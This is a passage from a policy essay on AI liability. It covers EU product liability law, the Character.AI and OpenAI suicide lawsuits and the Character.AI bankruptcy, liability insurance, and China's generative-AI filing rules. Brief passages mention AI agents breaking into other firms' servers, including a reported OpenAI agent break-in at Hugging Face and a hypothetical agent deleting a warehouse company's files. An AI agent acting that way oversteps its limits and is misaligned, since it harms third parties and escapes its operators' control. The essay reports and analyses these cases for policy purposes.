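| Who can claim | Individuals, companies and other organizations | Individuals, or someone who takes over or brings their claim |
| Losses covered | Any that national law compensates | Injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for work; loss of data not used for work |
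| Must the victim prove fault? | Yes, with some help | No |
| Whose evidence a court can order | Providers and users of high-risk systems, including companies outside the lawsuit | The defendant's, for any product |
| When | Before or during a lawsuit | During a lawsuit |

Under the Product Liability Directive, the claimant must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then require the defendant to organize its evidence and present it in an understandable form. National law may provide further ways to get evidence.

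Several presumptions help the claimant, though the defendant can rebut them all. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage, or if the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This last rule suits AI especially well because the claimant does not have to explain how the system works.

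A company can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the EU market or into service there, or that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. It can usually argue that the defect arose after the product's release, but not if the cause was software still under its control, such as an update.

The most important defense for AI developers may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will probably use this defense often, because researchers understand large models poorly. But it is judged against the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, including knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. If outside researchers publish evidence of a flaw in a chatbot that its developer still runs, the developer can hardly claim after that point that the flaw was undiscoverable.

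The directive sets no ceiling on damages, and a company cannot use a contract to avoid paying a victim. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. For products from outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative may also have to pay.

### Which countries are ready

An official correction, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), made the new rules start one day earlier, so they cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8 rather than December 9. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law, though a major update can make an old AI system count as a new product.

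Each member state must write the directive into its own law by December 9. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives the position less than four months before that deadline:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
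| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to finish implementing the product liability directive in the autumn, so the number of countries that have done so has probably risen. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. National rules will also differ on some points. Finland does not allow the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany allows it for most products.

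### Three claims

The patient with the insulin pump spends a week in hospital, pays €4,000 in medical costs and loses €6,000 in earnings. If the pump reached the market after December 8 in a country that has implemented the directive, the patient can claim the full €10,000 from the pump's maker, or from the software company if its system was defective. National law decides whether the patient also receives money for pain and suffering.

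The pump's memory records ten times the correct dose, which is an obvious malfunction, so the court will probably presume that the pump was defective. It can also presume that the defect caused the injury, because an overdose typically causes injuries of this kind. If a faulty update caused the problem, the maker cannot avoid liability by arguing that the pump was safe when it left the factory.

The case would be harder if a chatbot had told the patient to inject the wrong dose. The directive treats software as a product, but not information. The developer could argue that a wrong answer is only information, like an error in an e-book, and the patient could reply that the software itself was defective because it generated dangerous advice. Courts have not yet settled the question.

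If a bank's AI system mistakenly refuses an applicant a €20,000 loan and the applicant borrows the money elsewhere at 12% interest instead of 7%, the applicant pays about €2,900 more over five years. The Product Liability Directive provides no compensation, because purely financial loss and discrimination do not count as damage. The same limit applies to AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

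The applicant would have to use other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The applicant can demand an explanation, and can claim damages if the bank broke the regulation, for instance by using inaccurate data. If the system discriminated by ethnic origin or sex, the applicant can also bring a claim under EU equality law. But a lender may refuse a loan for many lawful reasons, and a mistaken refusal is not automatically illegal.

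The withdrawn directive would have given the applicant access to evidence because credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act. It would not have helped if a bank employee had made the final decision based on the system's advice. An expert's report could also cost more than the €2,900 at stake, an example of Zenner's point that many AI claims are too small to pursue when evidence is expensive.

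The last claimant is a warehouse company. While collecting delivery data, another firm's AI agent breaks into the warehouse company's servers and deletes files, costing the company €300,000 in repairs and lost business. It cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive because only individuals can. A photographer, as an individual, could claim for a laptop the agent ruined if it was partly for private use, but not for deleted photographs that served any professional purpose.

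If the warehouse company has a contract with the agent's operator, it can sue for breach of contract. Otherwise it must sue under national fault law and prove that the operator or developer was careless. The result may depend on the country. German law generally compensates negligent damage to property but not purely financial loss, while French law does not make this distinction. The withdrawn directive would have covered claims by companies and could have helped this one prove causation. But its disclosure rules would have applied only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent is usually not classified as one.

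Hugging Face would have faced the same problem if these rules had already taken effect when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The main model in that breach was also an unreleased prototype, and the Product Liability Directive does not apply to a product that nobody has placed on the EU market or put into service there. The directive therefore gives developers no financial reason to avoid damaging other businesses.

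### Records and the fear of lawsuits

A victim can use a company's records only if the company kept them and has to disclose them. As the European Commission noted in 2022, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs and documentation but gives injured people no right to see them. The Product Liability Directive gives them access for claims brought under it, but only to evidence the defendant has, which excludes any log the company never made. A court can also make the company organize its existing records.

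The product liability directive offers a partial remedy by having courts presume that a product was defective if the law required it to log its operation and it had no means of doing so. But the EU postponed the AI Act's logging rules, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, but not the liability rules that depend on them. Until the logging rules take effect, the presumption applies only where another law requires logs.

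Companies that fear lawsuits may therefore prefer to record less. But Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. They draw on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records reduce nuclear operators' exposure and help them get insurance.

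To see when each side is right, suppose that 100 people each claim €50,000 from a developer. A careless developer's system caused the harm in 40 cases and a careful developer's in 5, and a court could establish the truth in every case from the logs. Without logs, claimants win 10% of cases if they bear the burden of proof, and 90% if the court presumes a defect.

| Developer | Damages with logs | Without logs, claimant must prove a defect | Without logs, court presumes a defect |
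|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | €2m | €0.5m | €4.5m |
| Careful | €0.25m | €0.5m | €4.5m |

Leaving aside the cost of keeping them, logs save a company money when it would lose more claims without them than it was responsible for. The careful developer gains from keeping logs under either rule, but the careless one saves €1.5 million by having none, unless courts treat their absence as evidence against it. Kierans and colleagues are probably right about responsible developers, but the developers whose records victims need most have the least reason to keep them.

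The examples from other industries also come mostly from fields where documentation is compulsory. Aviation software must meet detailed record-keeping standards, and nuclear operators work under strict supervision. Companies benefit from good records under such rules, but they might not keep them voluntarily.

In an American negligence case, records of careful testing can show that a company behaved reasonably. Under the Product Liability Directive, taking care is not a defense, so those records help only if they show that the product worked safely or that nobody could have found the defect. They can also prove that the company knew about the defect.

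Lawyers' advice reflects both incentives. In *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, Bird & Bird tells companies to set up robust documentation systems. Reed Smith tells them to review how they retain documents, and warns that in many EU countries legal communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged. A company could respond to that warning by keeping better records or by writing less down. There is no evidence of which response is more common, because the new rules do not yet apply.

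### The calls of October 2026

Break-ins by AI agents over the summer revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament now saw gaps in the law. He said neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large AI companies ran experiments that could cause harm.

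Parliament debated the withdrawal on October 22. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called it "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI systems to phone chargers that explode and wanted the manufacturers to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in the AI Act and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones.

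According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Síkela defended the withdrawal by pointing to the AI Act and the new product liability rules. Those rules cover the patient's claim but not the warehouse company's. Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Jahangir that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone.

The industry has not opposed every form of liability. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A leading developer might prefer clear rules to unpredictable lawsuits, especially if its rivals had to follow them too.

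Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover AI testing and development as well as finished products. Reviving the 2022 text would not achieve that, because it would let courts order developers to disclose logs only for high-risk systems, and a model in a hacking test is not normally one. Parliament's researchers recommended in September 2024 that the directive also cover general-purpose AI.

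## Character.AI: lawsuits, settlement and bankruptcy

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so victims mostly rely on state law that judges developed for other products. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of that law against a chatbot company. The case arose from the death of a 14-year-old boy in February 2024 and ended in a settlement in January 2026, nine months before the company filed for bankruptcy.

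### The death and the complaint

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, many of them celebrities or figures from fiction. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google kept from the general public. They left in 2021 after failing to persuade the company to release a chatbot. They opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT. By spring 2023, investors had put in $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion. Character.AI therefore benefited at first from releasing a kind of product that Google, a more cautious company, had held back.

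Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, died by suicide after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot character (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the app was defectively designed for children and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn parents. Other families later filed similar suits.

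Garcia also sued Google because of its close ties to Character.AI. Two months before she sued, Google had rehired both of Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal.

No American law specifically covered companion chatbots when Character.AI launched. California's first such law, SB 243, took effect more than three years later, in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and it allows people to sue if a violation injures them.

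### What the judge decided in May 2025

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the plaintiff could be entitled to a legal remedy. Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but let most of the others continue, including claims against Google.

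The judge held that Character.AI was a product under product liability law where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of effective age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in the conversations. Courts may struggle to apply this distinction, because the way a company trains a chatbot largely determines what it writes.

The company also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which can block a damages award as well as a statute. It compared its chatbots to films and games whose makers had defeated similar lawsuits. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, which left the question open.

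Her decision left the main factual questions for trial: whether the app was defective, whether a defect caused the death, and how much responsibility Google bore. It also did not decide whether Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, covers text that a company's own model generates.

| Event | Date | Months since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI opens to the public | September 2022 | 0 |
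| Sewell Setzer III dies | February 2024 | 17 |
| Garcia sues | October 2024 | 25 |
| First ruling on the law | May 2025 | 32 |
| Settlement | January 2026 | 40 |
| Bankruptcy | October 2026 | 49 |

The first ruling came 32 months after launch. The court took only seven of those months, and most of the rest passed before anyone sued, because people normally cannot sue over an injury until it has happened. A faster court would therefore have shortened the delay only a little.

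### Why the settlement left no precedent

Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Google joined the settlement, and the parties did not publish the terms.

A precedent is a decision that later courts must follow, and in the American system it has to come from a higher court. Conway's ruling was a trial judge's decision, so other judges may find it persuasive but are free to disagree. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could make the ruling binding or overturn it, and before a jury could decide whether the design was defective.

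Garcia had every right to accept compensation and avoid a trial about her son's death. But the next family has to argue the same points, and other developers do not know what the settlement cost. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that companies facing many similar suits can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win, so the resulting precedents favor them.

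Around the time of the lawsuits, Character.AI added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to these changes, because state attorneys general, US senators and the Federal Trade Commission were also pressing the company.

### Why the company went bankrupt

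Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company's own figures suggest that the lawsuits did not cause the bankruptcy.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports the main figures from the chief executive's court declaration. From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At those costs, it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month for revenue, before legal fees.

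Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but considered the business unsustainable even without them. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs.

The lawsuits had a clearer effect on the sale. The company approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which it could not use. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, the company's banker said the litigation and regulatory problems had put bidders off. If so, the threat of large claims reduced the money available to pay those claims.

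### The sale and the remaining claims

On December 2, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. The bankruptcy court still has to approve both deals at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

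Not every family had settled, and states had their own claims. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the app encourages suicide and exposes minors to sexual conduct. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a case that enforces its laws, but it cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy. The pause does not normally protect other defendants, so a family that has also sued Google can usually continue its case against Google.

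The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Injured users would then have a claim on the sale money instead of on the business. An earlier $10 million contract with the same buyer went further by requiring the court to find that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). If the final order includes that term, the app will continue under an owner who owes nothing for past harm. Without such protection, a buyer would pay less, which would leave less money for claimants. But the protection also shows investors that a dangerous product can keep some of its value after its maker fails.

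People who have not yet sued could receive nothing. The company says its 163 million users are not creditors, and it planned to tell them about the case through blog posts and links in the app (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). A parent who learns about a child's chatbot conversations too late may miss the deadline for claims.

It is uncertain how much money will be left. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* that the company had about $59.4 million in cash around the time of the filing. Adding the cash from the two sales and subtracting losses of $8 million to $9 million a month until the end of the year leaves very roughly $70 million to $85 million, before professional fees. The company's debts exceed $50 million, so it might be able to pay for a few injuries, but not for many. Harrison Dupré reports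 that the attorneys general who oppose the sale count 2.1 million American accounts belonging to minors. If one in 10,000 of those minors had a valid claim for $1 million, the claims would total $210 million.

### The judgment-proof problem

The bankruptcy therefore illustrates the limit on what a company can pay, the variable A in the earlier inequality. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes how this limit affects a company's choice of precautions.

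Suppose a company with $50 million in assets could cause an accident that would do $500 million of harm, and it can choose among three levels of care. The company is strictly liable, and victims always win in court. "Total cost" means the cost of care plus expected harm.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
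| None | $0 | 2% | $10m | $1m |
| Basic | $0.5m | 0.8% | $4.5m | $0.9m |
| Thorough | $3m | 0.1% | $3.5m | $3.05m |

Thorough care is best for society, but the company chooses basic care because further care would mostly protect other people's money. With only $10 million in assets, it would take no care. It would need about $357 million in assets for thorough care to be worthwhile.

A negligence rule works slightly better in this example. If courts require thorough care, a company that provides it owes nothing after an accident, so assets of about $313 million are enough to make it comply. Shavell found more generally that a company that can't pay for the whole harm can still take proper care under negligence, as long as its assets aren't too low.

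Character.AI only partly fits the theory. When Sewell Setzer III died, the company could probably have paid for one wrongful death, so a lack of money does not explain why it did not protect children better. Uncertainty about whether a chatbot was a product and whether the First Amendment protected it probably did more to weaken the threat of damages.

A company's assets can also shrink before victims collect. In August 2024, after the death but before Garcia sued, the Google deal bought out Character.AI's investors. The deal was worth $2.7 billion, about 45 times the cash the company had when it went bankrupt. Nobody has shown that the parties meant to keep money from victims. But corporate law generally lets shareholders keep what they received from a solvent company, so a fixed fund or insurance policy protects victims better than a high valuation.

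### When the defendant can pay

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar legal questions about a much richer company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco that August. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and had encouraged him, and in October they added that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards.

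OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his death had other causes. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against the company that month, four of them over deaths. The Raines' case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so a $100 million award would have been 0.02% of its value. The company could pay one such award with little effect on its finances. The Raines' case could matter more than Garcia's if it reached an appeals court, because a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would apply to hundreds of millions of conversations. OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. By then, regulators were also asking questions, as they had with Character.AI.

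Causation is hard to prove in both cases. A jury has to decide what a vulnerable teenager would have done without the chatbot, and defendants can point to earlier depression or trouble at home. Money doesn't resolve that question for either side, though a rich defendant can afford to litigate it for longer.

### Insurers and AI exclusions

Liability insurance could increase the amount a company can pay, but some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms, to exclude generative AI harms from general business policies.

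Insurers have little past data for setting prices, and they worry about correlated losses. An insurer can pay for one large accident, but a fault in a popular model could injure thousands of policyholders' customers at once. Even leading developers have limited cover. The same newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower.

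An insurance exclusion can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how much money the company has. A rich company has to pay for its own accidents, so it has a stronger reason to avoid them. A poor company can lose only what it owns, so its victims go unpaid. Exclusions also affect businesses that use AI without building it. A hospital or school that loses cover may ask the developer to promise compensation or decide not to buy the system.

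Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could tell careful companies from careless ones. In the earlier example, suppose the law makes the company with $50 million buy cover for the full $500 million, and the insurer charges exactly the expected harm. The premium would be $10 million with no care, $4 million with basic care and $0.5 million with thorough care. Thorough care would then have the lowest total cost, at $3.5 million for the premium and the care together.

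If an insurer cannot observe how much care a company takes, it must charge the same premium regardless. The company then has no financial reason to take precautions, and takes less care than it did uninsured. Shavell reached the same conclusion in 1986. Insurers would therefore need access to developers' tests and incident records, so a duty to disclose them would support compulsory insurance.

### A lawsuit before the harm

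In November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported. They want to block further development of the most advanced models rather than wait for them to cause damage. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

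An injunction, a court order to stop, would work even if the harm were too large for anyone to pay for. It would also bind all five companies at once.

The nonprofits are unlikely to win. Like LASST in its suit against OpenAI, they must show a loss of their own, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused anyone a loss. Companies that warn AI could be disastrous are also not admitting that building it is unlawful. California judges can decline such cases when a decision would require them to set complex economic policy, and a judge may well think that legislators should decide whether to halt frontier AI. Even an unsuccessful suit might force companies to explain under oath how they reconcile their warnings with their plans, but only if it reaches the stage where the nonprofits can demand evidence.

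### Strict liability and near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using damages to prevent catastrophes. Weil argues that courts should make developers strictly liable by treating the training and use of the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives.

Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that did limited harm but could have been disastrous. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of causing a break-in that does $5 million of damage, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million, but nobody could collect damages after it. To make the developer take that $10 million into account, a court would have to add $100 million to the damages for the break-in, because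 the break-in happens only one time in ten.

This could address a weakness that the Hugging Face breach exposed, since a victim with small losses would have a strong reason to sue. But the extra damages depend heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which experts dispute. The right addition would be $10 million if that chance were one in a million, and $10 billion if it were one in a thousand.

Existing law is another obstacle. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of more than nine times the victim's actual losses will seldom be constitutional. The award in this example is 20 times those losses. The Court also ruled in 2007 that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, which makes it doubtful that a jury could punish a defendant for harm that never happened. A statute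 that fixed the amounts in advance might have a better chance.

Even then, the developer has to be able to pay the $100 million. Weil would therefore also require insurance, with the minimum cover depending on how dangerous a model is.

### Bills to widen or limit liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, settling nationally a question that Conway answered for one case. Individuals, states and the federal government could sue over defective designs and missing warnings, and developers could not use contracts to escape liability. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, adopted part of Weil's approach by proposing strict liability for some injuries to people who were not using the model.

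Other bills offer a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed one in June 2025 in the RISE Act. The act would protect developers that published technical documentation when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their systems, unless the developers had been reckless or worse. The professionals would remain responsible for checking the output. The Illinois proposal would similarly have limited liability for critical harm in exchange for disclosure.

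A safe harbor can encourage small developers to follow a good standard, because they know in advance how much care is enough. It works badly when the standard is weak or the company writes its own, since the developer then has no financial reason to do more. Disclosure alone is a particularly poor condition for protection, because a doctor who reads that a model makes mistakes with drug doses cannot correct the model, and the developer, who can, would have less reason to.

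None of these changes needs foreign partners, so the weakness of American liability law is mostly a domestic choice.

### Could liability deter too much?

A developer pays for the harm its product does but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical model would produce $500 million in benefits, of which the developer keeps $50 million, and cause $80 million in expected harm. Society would gain from its release, but a developer that has to pay for all the harm would lose $30 million, so it would not release the model.

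In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several American manufacturers out of the market for the whooping cough vaccine, and in 1986 Congress created a fund that pays injured children without a finding of fault. This is a good argument for separating compensation from blame when a product's benefits are large and widely shared. It gives less support for protecting companion chatbots, because users can more easily do without them and developers of paid services can pass some of the cost of liability on to customers.

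Another objection, that courts already adapt well enough, is only partly right. Conway applied product liability law to a chatbot without a new statute, and took only seven months. Case-by-case decisions also avoid fixing a rule before anyone understands the technology, as Dickinson prefers. But no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and general law still gives little help to a business that suffers a purely financial loss from a stranger's AI agent. Courts can correct such gaps only when a suitable victim sues and refuses to settle.

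Liability does least to deter the worst accidents. If an accident did $1 trillion of harm, a developer with $10 billion in assets could pay at most 1% of it, and executives who expected a catastrophe to kill them would not be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit afterwards. Nuclear power is the closest precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together cover about $16 billion per accident. The law also caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount, so operators would not pay for damage above it, and the government relies on licensing and inspection to prevent the largest accidents.

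## China's filing rules and the limits of national action

Licensing takes effect before an accident, so it can work even when a company could never pay for the harm. China applies a version of it to generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. This makes China the hardest case for the claim that fast technology and competition make the governance gap unavoidable. If the claim is right, China should have the gap too.

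### From ChatGPT to a binding rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules in April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release. It issued the final version, still titled "interim", with six other regulators on July 10, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The rules took effect on August 15, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, compared with 32 months for the EU's first duties for general-purpose models.

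China could act quickly because the CAC already had suitable procedures. Companies had been filing their recommendation algorithms with it since March 2022, and it had adopted rules on AI-generated images, voices and text days before ChatGPT came out. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that the country has no single comprehensive AI law, only separate rules for different technologies and services. The CAC could add new rules without revising the others or needing a legislative vote.

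Under the "dual filing" that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a chatbot provider must file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with the provincial office. For the second filing, the company tests its training data and the model's answers, then submits its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials can query the model themselves before the service joins the national list. An app that merely calls a model already on the list needs only local registration.

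The Chinese term means "filing for the record," but in practice the procedure works much like a license. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and could not open it to everyone until August 31, two weeks after the rules took effect.

The number of filed services has grown quickly, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

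| End of | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 133 services added in September and October 2026 included three that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion, a kind of product that Character.AI launched in the United States when no specific rule covered it. Checks before launch have evidently not prevented a crowded market. But the totals count only services that completed the process, so they do not show how many companies gave up or how long the others waited.

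### What the assessment tests

The rules, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, require content to uphold "socialist core values". They prohibit output that incites people to overthrow the state or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. Providers must protect privacy and intellectual property and take steps against discrimination.

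A national standard turns these requirements into tests. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the standard grew out of a technical document of February 2024. That document listed 31 risks, nearly all about content or people's rights. A provider had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

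A model could pass these tests and still be very good at breaking into computers. The 2024 document told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make weapons, but set no test for any of this. Counting forbidden answers is much easier, because the state decides which ones are forbidden.

Chinese officials know about the other risks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement and may move beyond human control. The framework is guidance rather than binding law, and it calls promoting innovation the first priority. In July 2026 the authorities had only started to build a safety benchmark for large models, as Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

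China has gone further on labels by requiring providers, since September 2025, to mark AI-generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and hidden data in the file. Platforms must check for the hidden data and warn users about content that appears synthetic. Providers can supply a copy without the notice if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility, but they must keep a record for at least six months. Services already live must also display their model's name and filing number, a requirement repeated for Beijing companies in Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

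Regulators enforce these duties at least some of the time. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes action in late 2025 over missing labels of both kinds. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports sanctions against Jianying and Jimeng AI, two apps from ByteDance, TikTok's original parent company. Labels help people recognize fake media, but taking a screenshot removes the hidden data.

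### Internal models and exported weights

The filing rules exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal deployment. A Chinese company that ran a hacking test like OpenAI's with an unreleased prototype would not have to file the model first, though laws against hacking would still apply to a break-in.

The filing rules also do not cover publishing a model's weights for foreigners to download, because that is not a service to the Chinese public. This is a large omission, since developers around the world use Chinese open-weight models as a cheap alternative to American ones.

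The government began to address exports on October 16, 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce proposed, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), to add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The additions cover large models, agents and computing clusters. A ministry spokesperson told journalists that the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. While the list remains a draft, companies must register before selling or licensing the listed technologies abroad.

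These controls come closer to addressing dangerous capabilities than the filing rules do, but they leave open-source release, the main route abroad, largely unrestricted. They exempt technology that is already open-source or described in published papers. New open-source releases would get an automatic license, which the spokesperson summarized as "report and go". The registration form covers the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and price, but the ministry's notice mentions no safety tests. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by October 22, and that the controls do not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps.

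### Did the wish to compete soften the rules?

The April 2023 draft was stricter than the final version. It required generated content to be true and accurate, gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced something forbidden, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final rules require only effective measures to improve accuracy. They dropped the three-month deadline and the specific fines, and added the exemption for research and an instruction for regulators to encourage innovation. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to submit a general AI law in 2023 and again in 2024, but left it out of its 2025 plan.

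Some of this softening was realistic, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will always tell the truth. The retreat from a general law is harder to explain as realism. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts saw Beijing weighing the security risks of open weights against its innovation strategy and thought tighter rules might be imminent. The October proposal was a mild version of what they expected.

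The filing rules barely affect Chinese developers' ability to compete with American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, so a company waiting for approval loses no Chinese customers to them, and its domestic rivals have to wait too. The profit lost by waiting (D in the earlier inequality) is therefore small. China was strict about filing but much more hesitant about internal research and exports, where strict rules could put its companies at a disadvantage.

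### What medicines and aircraft had that AI lacks

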